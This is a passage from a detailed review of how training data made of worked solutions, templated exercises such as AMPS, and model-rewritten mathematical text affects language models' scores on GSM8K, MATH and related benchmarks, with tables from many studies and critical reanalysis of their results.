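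The largest model solved 30 fewer problems when the solutions were left out of its fine-tuning data. This is the only one of these comparisons that varies the solutions in the training data, and it varies the MATH solutions used in fine-tuning. The gap is 1.2 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. That calculation treats the two scores as independent, although both versions were tested on the same problems. If both solved at least about 220 of the same problems, the gap would reach two standard errors. The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs, and including it would make the gap less certain.

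Only the last gap is clearly larger than noise. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 80 fewer problems when it wrote a full solution before its answer. Early errors that led to later ones may explain part of this, but another test suggests that the models had trouble even when they hadn't made earlier mistakes. The team gave the 0.7-billion-parameter GPT-2 part of the correct solution, in both fine-tuning and testing, and asked for the answer. Even with the whole solution except the answer, it was right about 40% of the time.

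Some of the solutions that led to correct answers were nonsense. One problem asks for the smallest value of (a² + b²)/(a − b) when a and b are positive, a is larger than b, and ab = 8. The model wrote several lines of meaningless algebra and ended with the correct answer, 8. On another problem, the model's solution was better than the official one. To count the three-digit numbers "ab5" that are divisible by 3, it noted that the two-digit number ab must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. A third of the 90 two-digit numbers do, so the answer is 30. The official solution lists six possible digit sums instead.

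Larger models seem to gain from writing steps. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, tested a family of Meta models trained mainly on scientific papers. On the mathematics questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, they compared direct answers with answers after written steps:

| Galactica model | Direct answer | Steps first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 27.1% | 24.6% |
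| 6.7 billion | 29.2% | 28.0% |
| 30 billion | 29.9% | 37.1% |
| 120 billion | 35.8% | 41.3% |

The two larger models gained 7.2 and 5.5 points. The two smaller models dropped slightly, but those drops mean little because guessing gives 25% on this test. GPT-2 may have been too weak in the 2021 experiments to use the kind of steps that AMPS was meant to teach.

### The forecast of 10³⁵ parameters

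In their forecast that a model would need 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that accuracy rises by a fixed number of points each time the number of parameters N is multiplied by ten. A line through the smallest and largest GPT-2 models gives

accuracy in % ≈ 6.9 + 1.28 × log₁₀(N / 1.5 billion)

Reaching 40% takes another 33.1 points, or about 26 more tenfold increases, for an N of about 10³⁵ parameters. The slope is quite uncertain because it depends on a gap of 1.5 points with a standard error of about 0.5. A slope one standard error steeper gives about 10²⁹ parameters, and one standard error flatter gives about 10⁴⁷. Nobody could build a model of any of these sizes, so the uncertainty did not affect the team's conclusion that larger models would not be enough.

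The formula can also predict the scores of later models. Taylor and colleagues list results for their own model and for two from Google, PaLM and Minerva. The last row is for the Olmo 3 base model.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Score predicted by the line | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 | 10.2% | 8.8% |
| Galactica | 120 | 9.3% | 20.4% |
| Minerva | 540 | 10.2% | 33.6% |
| Olmo 3 | 32 | 8.6% | 43.8% |

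PaLM, a general model, scored close to the prediction. Minerva, which is PaLM after further training on mathematical text, has the same number of parameters but scored almost four times as high. Wang and colleagues list Minerva's mathematical data as 38.5 billion tokens from research papers and web pages, about 5% as many as the 780 billion in PaLM's original corpus. Olmo 3 trained on much more mathematics and scored higher still with fewer parameters. The prediction was roughly right about the effect of adding parameters alone.

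These models had solved examples in their prompts and wrote out steps before answering, whereas the GPT-2 models the formula was based on answered directly. This difference in testing explains some of the gap between the predicted and actual scores. But PaLM had the same kind of prompt and still scored only 8.8%.

### The collapse in MathPile's test

Wang and colleagues tested AMPS in 2023 as part of their work on MathPile. They continued pretraining Mistral 7B on one source at a time, for three passes with the same settings. They then tested it with few-shot prompts, without fine-tuning it first.

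| Text added | Tokens trained on (billions) | GSM8K | MATH | SAT-Math | MMLU-Math | MathQA | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47.38% | 10.08% | 47.27% | 44.92% | 23.51% | 27.95% |
| Textbooks | 0.56 | 48.97% | 12.10% | 56.36% | 48.93% | 30.38% | 33.07% |
| Wikipedia | 0.18 | 49.96% | 9.96% | 53.63% | 47.16% | 28.97% | 35.43% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.87 | 43.06% | 11.66% | 47.27% | 43.51% | 27.67% | 30.70% |
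| Web pages | 1.83 | 45.56% | 9.88% | 50.45% | 45.17% | 25.79% | 31.88% |
| Research papers (sample) | 0.38 | 47.91% | 7.50% | 42.72% | 46.34% | 18.05% | 27.55% |
| All of the above except papers | 4 | 49.88% | 11.70% | 43.18% | 43.75% | 23.24% | 25.19% |
| OpenWebMath (sample) | 0.59 | 43.21% | 7.86% | 47.72% | 47.52% | 21.80% | 24.80% |
| AMPS | 1 | 0.08% | 0.82% | 3.18% | 0.47% | 10.99% | 8.27% |
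| DeepMind Mathematics | 5 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

After training on AMPS, Mistral solved roughly one problem on the entire GSM8K test, and its correct answers on MATH fell from 504 to 41. Training on the answer-only DeepMind Mathematics set gave even worse results. No other source had nearly as large an effect. Training on the textbooks raised all six scores, although a model had written most of the books. The 2-point gain on MATH is over three standard errors, but the 1.6-point gain on GSM8K could be chance, since that test is much smaller.

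Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the "narrow, monotonous structure" of the two exercise collections. They consider such data unsuitable on its own and cite earlier work in which it was more useful alongside broader text. Their own experiments don't test that combination, because their mixture of 4 billion tokens contains no AMPS. Training on the mixture gave lower scores than training on textbooks alone on every test except GSM8K, where the mixture was 0.9 points ahead.

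SAT-Math and MMLU-Math have four options per question, and MathQA and AQuA have five, so random guessing would score 20% to 25%. After training on AMPS, Mistral scored between 0.47% and 10.99% on these benchmarks. Even a model with no mathematical ability would score near chance if it always named an option, so most of Mistral's outputs probably did not contain an answer in a form that the scoring program recognised.

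AMPS could plausibly have caused this, because its problems have no lettered options and most end in a short formula between dollar signs. After training on a billion tokens of it, Mistral may have continued any question in the style of AMPS, whatever format the few-shot examples used.

The model may also have stopped writing steps, because most of the Mathematica problems give only a final answer. But that alone would not explain the score of 0.08%, since the model that Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned to answer without steps scored 5.2%.

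Another possible cause is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on new data. In ordinary pretraining, the loss rises if a model gets worse at reading word problems, because the training text contains ordinary language. Training on a collection of exercises with a few hundred fixed wordings does not penalize this decline. Wang and Lu saw a mild form of forgetting when they trained their whole network on artificial arithmetic.

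Briefly fine-tuning the collapsed model on correctly formatted examples would help separate the two explanations. A model can learn an answer format from a few examples, but it could not recover lost mathematical ability so quickly. Such fine-tuning may also explain why the 2021 experiment showed no collapse, since Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned every model on MATH after pretraining on AMPS and before testing. Their GPT-2 models also had very little mathematical ability to lose.

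The two experiments probably also mixed the parts of AMPS in different proportions. The 2021 team gave extra weight to the Khan Academy problems. If Wang and colleagues did not, these problems made up only about 2% of their total, and their result would mostly reflect the effect of the Mathematica scripts rather than that of teachers' worked solutions.

### Skills that stay inside the templates

Mishra, Finlayson and colleagues (2022) also trained on the Mathematica problems, as part of *Līla*, a mathematics benchmark that combines 20 datasets. They included only a sample of AMPS because its many templated questions would otherwise have dominated the benchmark. Each problem comes with a short Python program that calculates the answer. The team fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, either to give the answer directly or to write a program, which a computer then ran.

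Writing programs greatly improved scores on most AMPS topics. On five of the six, the model that wrote programs had F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.96, while the model that answered directly scored between 0.03 and 0.24. F1 gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, and a perfect score is 1. On geometry, the model that wrote programs scored 0.07 and the one that answered directly scored 0.26. In one example, a model from the project gave −8 as the determinant of a 3 × 3 matrix when it answered directly, but its program called a standard library function and returned the correct answer, 15.

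Mishra and colleagues also kept some datasets out of training to see whether the skills carried over. The table shows the models that wrote programs, each fine-tuned on one area of mathematics.

| Area | Training data | New problems from the training datasets | Problems from other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | AMPS only | 0.839 | 0.034 |
| Algebra | AMPS and four other sets | 0.348 | 0.051 |
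| Calculus | AMPS and one DeepMind set | 0.486 | 0.334 |

The statistics model did well on new AMPS problems but failed almost completely on probability word problems from MathQA. The algebra model also failed on unfamiliar word problems. The calculus model's performance dropped less, but its unfamiliar problems were also templated exercises, taken from another DeepMind module. The statistics model's failure is partly due to a change of topic, because the AMPS scripts ask for quantities such as medians and variances, while MathQA asks for the chance of drawing particular objects. Even so, the pattern fits the view that a model trained on a few templates learns to recognise those templates.

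Templated problems can still be useful preparation for a similar task. *Automated Discovery of Integral with Deep Learning* (2024) tests whether a GPT-Neo model can learn integration without having seen any calculus. It therefore avoids the already pretrained version of the model and pretrains it on 1.99 million algebra and number theory problems from the Mathematica part of AMPS, then trains it on integrals. With longer pretraining on AMPS, the share of correct integrals rose from 74.1% to 80.2% and then stopped rising. The already pretrained version, which had trained on general text, reached 82.4%. Unlike the 2021 experiment, this one compared the same model after different amounts of AMPS pretraining. However, the final task was as uniform as the AMPS exercises, and the model made five passes through examples of it before the test.

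### The Khan Academy problems in Galactica

Galactica is the clearest case in which Khan Academy problems from AMPS were part of a broad pretraining mixture. Taylor and colleagues included 3,835 of them and rewrote them to enclose the working in special markers. They also tried to add small steps that the solutions skipped, but describe this work as fairly incomplete. The model was trained on the whole corpus, including these problems, about four times.

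The Khan problems made up 1.5 million of the corpus's 106 billion tokens, or about one in 70,000. Other data with marked working included the GSM8K training problems, 9,314 exercises generated from 50 templates, and 921 solutions that the team wrote from examples on the internet. Together these came to 9 million tokens. Research papers made up 83% of the corpus.

The 120-billion-parameter Galactica model scored 20.4% on MATH with five solved examples in its prompt, and 16.6% with no examples and only the marker that starts the working. PaLM scored 8.8% with over four times as many parameters. Galactica's lead could come from the papers in its training data, the marked solutions, the way it splits numbers into single digits, or all of these. Taylor and colleagues suggest that larger and more varied sets of marked solutions would bring further gains, and they rate their 921 handwritten solutions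 as the best of the four sets.

The Khan Academy part of AMPS is so small that its effect is hard to measure. Galactica's versions of the problems average about 390 tokens each, so the roughly 100,000 Khan problems in AMPS would total about 39 million tokens, or 0.04% of Galactica's corpus. Researchers could generate more problems from the same templates, but Līla's results suggest that putting new numbers in old templates might add little.

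None of these experiments isolates the effect of the Khan Academy exercises. The 2021 models were trained on them together with the Mathematica problems, as Mistral probably was. Līla and the integration study appear to have used only Mathematica problems, and Galactica has no matching run without the Khan problems. It is therefore unknown whether the Khan Academy exercises, for which the collection is known, improve a model's mathematics.

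## Worked solutions compared with general mathematical text

If a model improves after extra training on worked solutions, it may simply have needed more mathematics. To test whether worked solutions teach more per token than other mathematical text, researchers have to keep the amount of mathematics fixed and replace one kind with the other. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the Chinese tutoring company TAL Education Group, made this comparison in *Advancing Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models* using Llama 2, Meta's open 2023 model.

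### Replacing half of the mathematics

In each run, the team continued pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for 25,000 steps, or about 105 billion tokens. Mathematics made up 60% of these, about 63 billion tokens. The other 40% came from a 48.3-billion-token pool of general text, such as research papers, code and Wikipedia, so that the model would not lose its other abilities.

In the baseline run, all the mathematics came from a pool of 14.7 billion tokens of general mathematical text, mainly OpenWebMath. Three other runs used 7.5 billion tokens of this text and 7.2 billion tokens of problems with solutions, the same total, and differed in how often the program sampled from each. Another run used only the problems with solutions. The pools are much smaller than 63 billion tokens, so the model saw most of the mathematics several times.

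Besides GSM8K and MATH, the team tested the models on Chinese exam questions translated into English. GAOKAO comes from the 2023 and 2024 university entrance exams, and ZHONGKAO from the 2023 high school entrance exam. The numbers of passes over the data in the table are estimated from run lengths and mixing ratios.

| Solutions as a share of the mathematics | Passes through general mathematical text | Passes through solutions | GSM8K | MATH | GAOKAO | ZHONGKAO | Average |
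|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before the extra training | – | – | 14.40% | 5.10% | 4.26% | 16.48% | 10.06% |
| 0% (baseline) | 4.3 | – | 28.20% | 9.48% | 8.09% | 30.68% | 19.11% |
| 30% | 5.9 | 2.6 | 42.15% | 19.48% | 22.55% | 63.26% | 36.86% |
| 50% | 4.2 | 4.4 | 44.88% | 19.72% | 20.00% | 66.29% | 37.72% |
| 70% | 2.5 | 6.1 | 48.29% | 20.78% | 23.40% | 67.05% | 39.88% |
| 100% | – | 8.7 | 40.11% | 25.12% | 29.79% | 68.18% | 40.80% |

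General mathematical text raised Llama 2's average by 9 points. Replacing half of that text with worked solutions increased the gain to 28 points and the number of MATH problems solved from 474 to 986. That gap is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test problems, but the team trained each version only once.

The run trained only on solutions gained 31 points from 7.2 billion distinct tokens, while the baseline gained 9 from 14.7 billion. The gain per distinct token was about seven times as large with solutions. Both runs processed the same total number of tokens, so the gain per token processed was a little over three times as large.

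Chen and colleagues compare their later experiments with a further run that included solutions, which scored 47.84% on GSM8K, 20.12% on MATH and 39.50% on average. The paper is inconsistent about this run's training data, describing it as 7.2 billion tokens of solutions with either 7.5 billion or 14.7 billion tokens of general mathematical text. With the larger amount, the model would have had about 50% more mathematical data in total than the baseline. This matters little for the main result, because the three mixed runs in the table, whose composition is clear, have averages within 3 points of this run's.

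The solutions probably did more than teach the model to finish an answer properly. Base models often ramble or repeat themselves, so the team briefly fine-tuned both the baseline and the later model on 1% of the solutions. This mostly removed such faults and raised their averages to 23.73% and 43.54%. The gap between them was 20.4 points before this fine-tuning and 19.8 after.

### How large a share of solutions

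Raising the share of solutions from 0% to 30% added 17.8 points to the average, and raising it from 30% to 100% added another 3.9. Chen and colleagues conclude that a higher proportion is better, but this was not always true on individual tests. The model trained on 70% solutions solved 108 more of the roughly 1,300 GSM8K problems than the model trained on solutions alone, but 217 fewer of the 5,000 MATH problems.

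General mathematical text therefore seems to have been useful for everyday word problems and less useful for competition problems. This only partly fits the make-up of the two sources, because OpenWebMath's forum threads also contain solutions. The experiment compares clean pairs of problems and solutions with text that has some solutions scattered through it.

*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a much larger experiment, which pretrained models from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens. The researchers kept the share of mathematics constant but replaced part of it with mathematical text that a classifier had marked as highly structured. This text averaged 4.4 derivation steps, compared with 3.4 in the mathematical data as a whole, and was about five times as long. Scores rose by 23% on MATH and 48% on OlympiadBench, a set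 of olympiad problems, but fell by 6% on GSM8K. These appear to be relative changes, so the gains in points may be modest.

The classifier was trained on program code to recognize structure, and it selected text by its form without checking for a problem and its solution. The result is therefore indirect evidence about worked solutions. Zhao and colleagues also tested only one replacement ratio and do not claim that a larger one would be better.

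### Long solutions and short ones

Chen and colleagues also tested which solutions help most. They sorted about 5 billion tokens of their solutions by the number of reasoning steps, then added either the shortest or the longest group to the baseline's data.

| Solutions added to the baseline | Tokens (billions) | GSM8K | MATH | Four-test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.20% | 9.48% | 19.11% |
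| 1 to 3 steps | 1.15 | 37.98% | 15.70% | 30.79% |
| 8 or more steps | 2.05 | 45.79% | 23.96% | 41.51% |

The long solutions gave almost twice the gain of the short ones, which the team takes as a reason to prepare harder problems for continued pretraining. But the long solutions, though fewer, also contained almost twice as many tokens in total. The gain per billion tokens was nearly the same, at 10.2 points for the short solutions and 10.9 for the long ones.

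The amount of text probably does not explain the whole difference. The runs with all 7.2 billion tokens of solutions averaged between 36.86% and 40.80%, so 2 billion tokens of long solutions did at least as well as a collection more than three times the size. The paper does not give the mixing ratio for the difficulty runs, so it is unclear how often the model saw each set.

Training on long solutions also worked better for easy problems. On test problems that need few steps, the baseline solved 14.86%, the model trained on short solutions 27.61% and the model trained on long solutions 35.78%. Long solutions may have helped here because they contain many small steps of the kind that short problems need. On the problems with the most steps, the three models solved only 4.85%, 6.27% and 9.32%, respectively.

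### How strong the opponent was

Chen and colleagues chose Llama 2 because it is older than OpenWebMath and so could not have trained on it. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it also makes large gains easier because Llama 2 solves only 5% of MATH to begin with. The team later trained the stronger Llama 3 8B on a mixture with 46.7 billion tokens of general mathematical text and 51.1 billion tokens of solutions, many of them written by models. Its score rose from 58.38% to 81.20% on GSM8K and from 17.04% to 60.38% on MATH. There was no matching run with general text in place of the solutions, so these large gains do not show whether the solutions helped more than general text would have.

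OpenWebMath was also a fairly weak opponent. In the shorter runs by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, it gave the lowest GSM8K and MATH scores of four web collections. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, found a larger gap when they trained copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model for 150 billion tokens on one collection each:

| Collection | Size (billion tokens) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
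| No mathematical training | – | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| MathPile | 8.9 | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6 | 11.5% | 8.9% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus | 120.2 | 23.8% | 13.6% |

The DeepSeekMath Corpus comes from the same web archive as OpenWebMath but is nearly nine times as large. The model went through OpenWebMath about 11 times and the larger collection little more than once. Shao and colleagues observed that scores from training on the small collections soon stopped rising. The solutions in Chen and colleagues' experiment would probably have had a smaller lead over better web text. They would probably still have led on MATH, where training on the larger collection raised the score 4.7 points above OpenWebMath's and training on the solutions raised it at least 10 points above, though the models differ too much for a firm comparison.

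Shao and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter code model on another 500 billion tokens, 56% from the DeepSeekMath Corpus and the rest from papers, code and ordinary web text. Without a separate collection of worked solutions, the base model scored 64.2% on GSM8K and 36.2% on MATH. When Chen and colleagues tested the same model with their own method, it averaged 46.41% across four tests, above every Llama 2 run in their main comparison, though it had also trained on almost five times as many tokens. Worked solutions may therefore be a more efficient source of mathematical skill than general text, but not a necessary one.

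### Training problems that resemble the tests

Solutions could also raise test scores more per token than general mathematical text because the tests consist of the same kind of problem. Chen and colleagues' collection has 25 million problems from NuminaMath, Līla and private sources. NuminaMath has about 860,000 competition-style problems, and Līla includes only a sample of AMPS, so most of the 25 million are probably private. Other researchers can't inspect the private problems or use them to repeat the experiment.

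One of the team's own tests suggests that resemblance matters a lot. They added either 0.83 billion tokens of middle-school solutions or 0.89 billion tokens of high-school solutions to the baseline's data. The table shows the change from the baseline in points.

| Solutions added | GSM8K | MATH | GAOKAO (university entrance) | ZHONGKAO (high-school entrance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle school | +1.22 | +5.56 | 0.00 | +24.03 |
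| High school | −4.24 | +4.34 | +14.89 | +3.51 |

Each set of solutions mostly raised the score on the exam for its own school level. Middle-school solutions did not raise the university entrance exam score, and high-school solutions lowered the GSM8K score. If solutions taught a general skill of working step by step, the gains should have been more even across exams. The MATH score rose by about 5 points in both cases, so some of the benefit carried over.

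The ZHONGKAO gains are less exact than they look because the team seems to have compared results from two versions of the test. The baseline's score of 30.68% fits a test with 528 questions, but the scores of the two models in this table fit one with 658, the number reported in the paper. The mismatch could change the size of the 24-point gain but is unlikely to eliminate it.

### Comparisons on other models

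*MegaMath* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison on TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters. The team used language models to extract questions and answers from web pages and fill in missing steps. They then continued pretraining TinyLlama on 5 billion tokens of either this material or FineMath's best web pages. They averaged scores over five core mathematics tests, including GSM8K and MATH, and over five others that are less closely related to mathematics or give less stable scores.

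| Training text | Core tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| FineMath web pages | 28.3 | 19.6 |
| WebInstruct, an earlier question-and-answer set | 34.6 | 17.6 |
| Questions and answers, first version | 39.2 | 19.5 |
| Questions and answers, final version | 48.8 | 23.6 |

Models trained on any of the three question-and-answer sets scored higher on the core tests than those trained on the web pages, and the best set led by 20.5 points. On the other tests, the best set led by only 4 points, and the other two did no better than the web pages. This pattern would be expected if much of the benefit comes from practice with the kind of question used in the core tests. The result also depends heavily on how models prepared the material, since the final version scored almost 10 points higher than the first on the core tests.

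Solutions gave a much smaller advantage when they were only a small part of the mixture. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 20 billion tokens. Replacing 10% of the good mathematical web text with questions and solutions improved the base model's scores only marginally. After reinforcement learning, models trained on short solutions did no better than those trained on web text alone. Long solutions, in which a model checks and corrects itself, brought a clear gain but made reinforcement learning less stable.

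The short solutions in that test came from the MegaMath web pages. In further runs, Wang and colleagues varied the share of solutions from 10% to 40%. They found that solutions built from GSM8K and MATH, or from similar problems, helped more after reinforcement learning than those from web pages. The gains levelled off at about 30% solutions, which they attribute to repetitive data.

Among their final models, the stronger ones gained less, though this is only a rough comparison. The team first trained Llama models of three sizes on 200 billion tokens, of which 5% were questions and solutions, and then on another 20 billion, of which 30% were. During the second stage, the version trained with short solutions improved on GSM8K by 14.0 points at 1 billion parameters (from 30.93%), 7.4 at 3 billion (from 55.95%) and 5.8 at 8 billion (from 71.27%). No model went through the second stage without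 the extra solutions, so some of these gains may come from the additional training itself.

Two other studies found that broad text contributed more than smaller specialised sources. *MathCoder2* (2024) tested a 1.3-billion-parameter code model, starting from filtered OpenWebMath. It reports that textbooks, model-written data and code each added a noticeable but small gain, partly because there was much less of each. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) left out one pretraining source at a time when training very small models, then measured the loss on text about mathematics, code and general knowledge. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of general educational web pages, raised the loss most across the three fields. Neither study compares equal amounts of worked solutions and general mathematical text, but both suggest that the rest of the mixture matters.

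### Why a mixture may work best

The most detailed test of the mixing ratio comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*. They pretrained a 150-million-parameter version of Olmo 3 on 10 billion tokens, varying the share of solutions from 0% to 100% in steps of 10% and using FineMath for the rest. They measured the average loss per token on the solutions to GSM8K's test problems, but did not report accuracy. The table includes about half of their runs, with estimates of how often the model saw each solution.

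| Share of solutions | Passes through the solutions | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1.785 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 1.613 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 1.608 |
| 30% | 10.8 | 1.674 |
| 50% | 18 | 1.768 |
| 70% | 25 | 2.035 |
| 100% | 36 | 7.513 |

The best mixture modestly improved the typical probability that the model gave the correct next token, from about 17% (a loss of 1.785) to about 20% (a loss of 1.608). The benefit was gone at 50%, and at 100% the typical probability was about one in 1,800. Wang and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained Mistral on AMPS alone for their MathPile tests.

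The solutions amount to only 277 million tokens, so raising their share of the training data also means repeating them more. At 100%, the loss on the training data fell to 0.2 while the loss on GSM8K kept rising, which suggests that the model was memorising the solutions. Chen and colleagues' run with solutions alone did not collapse, but it had 26 times as many distinct tokens, started from a pretrained model and used 40% general text. The 20% optimum may therefore be due more to the size of this collection than to solutions in general.

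Huang and colleagues also propose that mixtures help because models learn many separate facts from general text and learn to chain facts together from solutions, which include only some of those facts. They tested this with an artificial task in which a model starts from one of 64 items and follows a chain of relations, each leading to another item. Some training examples gave only the first link. Others gave whole chains, but these used only some of the links. Models trained on a mixture did better on chains that needed the remaining links than models trained on either kind alone.

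For a simplified model, they proved that the best weight for the single facts is approximately

β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L(1 − q)

If 30% of the facts never appear in a chain, the best weight on single facts is 0.54 for two-step chains and 0.60 for four-step chains. The best weight always lies between one third and two thirds. The team explains that longer chains call for more single facts because each long chain uses up more of the training budget. These weights apply to the loss in a very simple model and can't be used to set the mix of real text.

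Their natural-language test of difficulty does not confound length with amount, as Chen and colleagues' experiment did. They split the solutions into an easier and a harder half of 133.9 million tokens each and mixed each half with FineMath at 10%, 20% and 30%. They report that the best share of general text was larger for the harder half, as the theory predicts. If that holds for larger models, a team that follows Chen and colleagues' advice to collect harder problems would also need a larger share of general mathematical text in the mixture.

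## Solutions extracted, rewritten or written by models

Researchers have far fewer worked solutions than their computing power could process. The 25 million problems that Chen and colleagues gathered contain only 7.2 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what one of their training runs processes. Training for longer means repeating the same problems, which risks memorisation, and copyright limits the supply further. Several teams have therefore used language models to produce more or better solutions from the material they have.

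### Extracting questions and answers from web pages

Many web pages contain exercises, but a forum reply may give an answer without steps, or bury the steps among greetings and signatures. For MegaMath, a collection of 371.6 billion tokens released in April 2025, Zhou and colleagues had two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, process mathematical pages in two stages:

1. The model reads a page and decides whether it contains a mathematical question. If so, it copies out the question, and the answer if there is one, in a form that makes sense without the page.
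2. The model then receives the pair and improves the answer. If the answer has no explanation, it adds only the steps needed to reach that answer. If the steps are already there, it puts them in a clearer order.

If a forum reply to the Khan Academy problem about the history class were only the number 24, the model would add the intermediate results, 15 and 4. If the reply gave a wrong answer, such as 40, the instructions would still call for steps that lead to 40. Zhou and colleagues do not describe checking whether the answers are right.

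The result is 22.6 million pairs with an average length of 308 tokens, or 7 billion tokens in all. Changes to the instructions raised scores on the core mathematics tests by almost 10 points between the first and final versions of these pairs. Asking for an explanation that a five-year-old could follow added 2.1 points, and stressing that the information should be complete added another 7.5. This fits Nadgir and colleagues' experiments, in which models learned far more from solutions that included every intermediate result.

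### Rewriting whole pages

Other teams use a model to clean and rewrite the page. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (Fujii, Tajima and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B pages from FineMath-4+, the highest-scoring part of the FineMath web collection, and instructed it to act as a mathematics tutor. The model removed footers, dates and privacy notices, filled in missing context, and wrote out the solution step by step. The rewritten collection, SwallowMath, has 2.3 billion tokens, while FineMath-4+ has 9.6 billion.

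To test the rewriting, the team continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on about 50 billion tokens. Two thirds of these were Japanese, because the team builds bilingual models, and less than 5% were mathematics. Replacing the original FineMath pages with the rewritten ones raised the score on GSM8K by 12.4 points and on MATH by 7.6. The comparison is unusually clean because everything else in the mixture stayed the same, but it can't separate the effects of removing clutter and adding steps, since the rewriting model did both at once.

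Llama 3.3 might also have memorized test problems and included them in the pages it rewrote. Fujii and colleagues therefore tested the models trained on each version of the pages on GSM-Plus, a benchmark published after Llama 3.3's training data ends. The model trained on the rewritten pages still scored higher, 46.5% to 35.8%. But GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems, so if Llama 3.3 had memorized GSM8K, its rewritten pages could still have given that model an advantage.

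Rewriting takes a lot of computation. The first rewriting stage for the team's larger collection of program code took about 23,700 hours of GPU time, as much as 15 of their training runs. Rewriting took 22% more computation than using the same model to score the code and discard the worst, but it raised results on a programming test by 7 to 9 points, while scoring raised them by less than one. Other teams can also reuse the rewritten text.

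### Checking steps by running them

*MathCoder 2* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) checked computations extracted from mathematical texts by running code. Llama 3.1 70B picked out each complex computation in a text and listed its conditions, formula and result. The model then wrote a short Python program for the computation, and the team kept the example only if the program's output matched the result. For the history class, the conditions would be 60 students and a ratio of 9 to 6, the formula 60 × 6 ÷ 15, and the result 24, so the team would discard the example if the program printed 40.

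This check removed about one eighth of the text and left 2.7 billion tokens. When the team added these to 16.5 billion tokens of other mathematical data, Llama 3 8B rose from 34.7% to 38.4% on MATH and from 65.8% to 69.9% on GSM8K. They also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on different versions of the added text:

| Added to the same basic data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Steps paired with programs | 17.8% | 25.5% |
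| Steps only | 16.7% | 22.7% |
| Programs only | 14.6% | 22.1% |
| Texts rewritten without programs | 15.7% | 21.3% |

The pairs did best on both tests, but they beat steps alone by less than two standard errors on each. The programs may therefore have been more useful for catching mistakes than as training text. The check can also miss mistakes, because one model writes both the result and the program. If it misreads a condition the same way both times, the two will agree.

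Zhou and colleagues adopted the method for MegaMath and added a filter that checks programs before they run and rejects any that open files or use the network. The method produced 50.3 billion tokens, seven times as many as their question-answer pairs. A small model trained only on this text averaged 30.8 on the core tests when it wrote out steps and 46.5 when it could solve the problems with programs. A model trained only on web text scored 19.0 and 15.6, respectively.

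### Adding thoughts to a document

In *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model up to 2,000 tokens of a document and told it to simulate the thoughts of an expert reading it and to skip trivial details. They trained on the unaltered document followed by these thoughts, and computed the loss on every token of both.

One of their documents is a single sentence stating that 890 is the largest positive integer n for which n³ + 100 is divisible by n + 10. The thoughts take 1,054 tokens. Dividing n³ + 100 by n + 10 leaves a remainder of −900, so n + 10 has to divide 900. The largest divisor of 900 is 900, which gives n = 890. Because the thoughts come after the document, the model has to predict the first 890 without their help, and afterwards it can copy the number. It can learn from the thoughts how the remainder leads to the answer.

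The team pretrained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on educational and mathematical web pages, using 100 billion tokens for each. The baseline was trained on only the original pages, and the other model was trained on pages with thoughts written by Qwen3 8B. The team also included Llama 3.1 8B for comparison.

| Model | Training tokens (billions) | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | Average of five tests |
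|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages only | 100 | 19.2% | 9.1% | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| Pages with thoughts | 100 | 50.1% | 21.8% | 46.7% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15,000 | 47.0% | 14.1% | 57.6% | 46.8% |

The baseline matched the other model in design and number of training tokens, and it trained on about three times as many documents. But none of its text came from Qwen3 8B, which had already learned a lot of mathematics and could pass it on through the thoughts. The thoughts also tend to be longer for mathematical pages, so adding them shifts the mixture towards mathematics. A third run on pages that Qwen3 8B rewrote without reasoning about them would have shown how much the reasoning itself contributed.

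The number of training tokens also leaves out the compute used to write the thoughts, about 20,000 GPU hours. Training one model took roughly 5,400 GPU hours (32 newer GPUs for about a week).

The method helped most relative to the baseline when there was little original text. With 10 billion tokens of original pages and 40 billion tokens of training, the baseline trained on each page four times and scored 6.7% on GSM8K, while the model trained with thoughts trained on each page once and scored 30.5%. Wang and colleagues also continued pretraining the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 40 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it. Its score on MATH-500 was 59.8% with or without continued pretraining on plain pages, and 72.0% with continued pretraining on pages with thoughts.

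### A strong model correcting a weak one

Chen and colleagues compared four ways of making new examples from the same problems. They used about 14 million problems from their collection as seeds, selected by how complete the data was and how many steps the solutions had.

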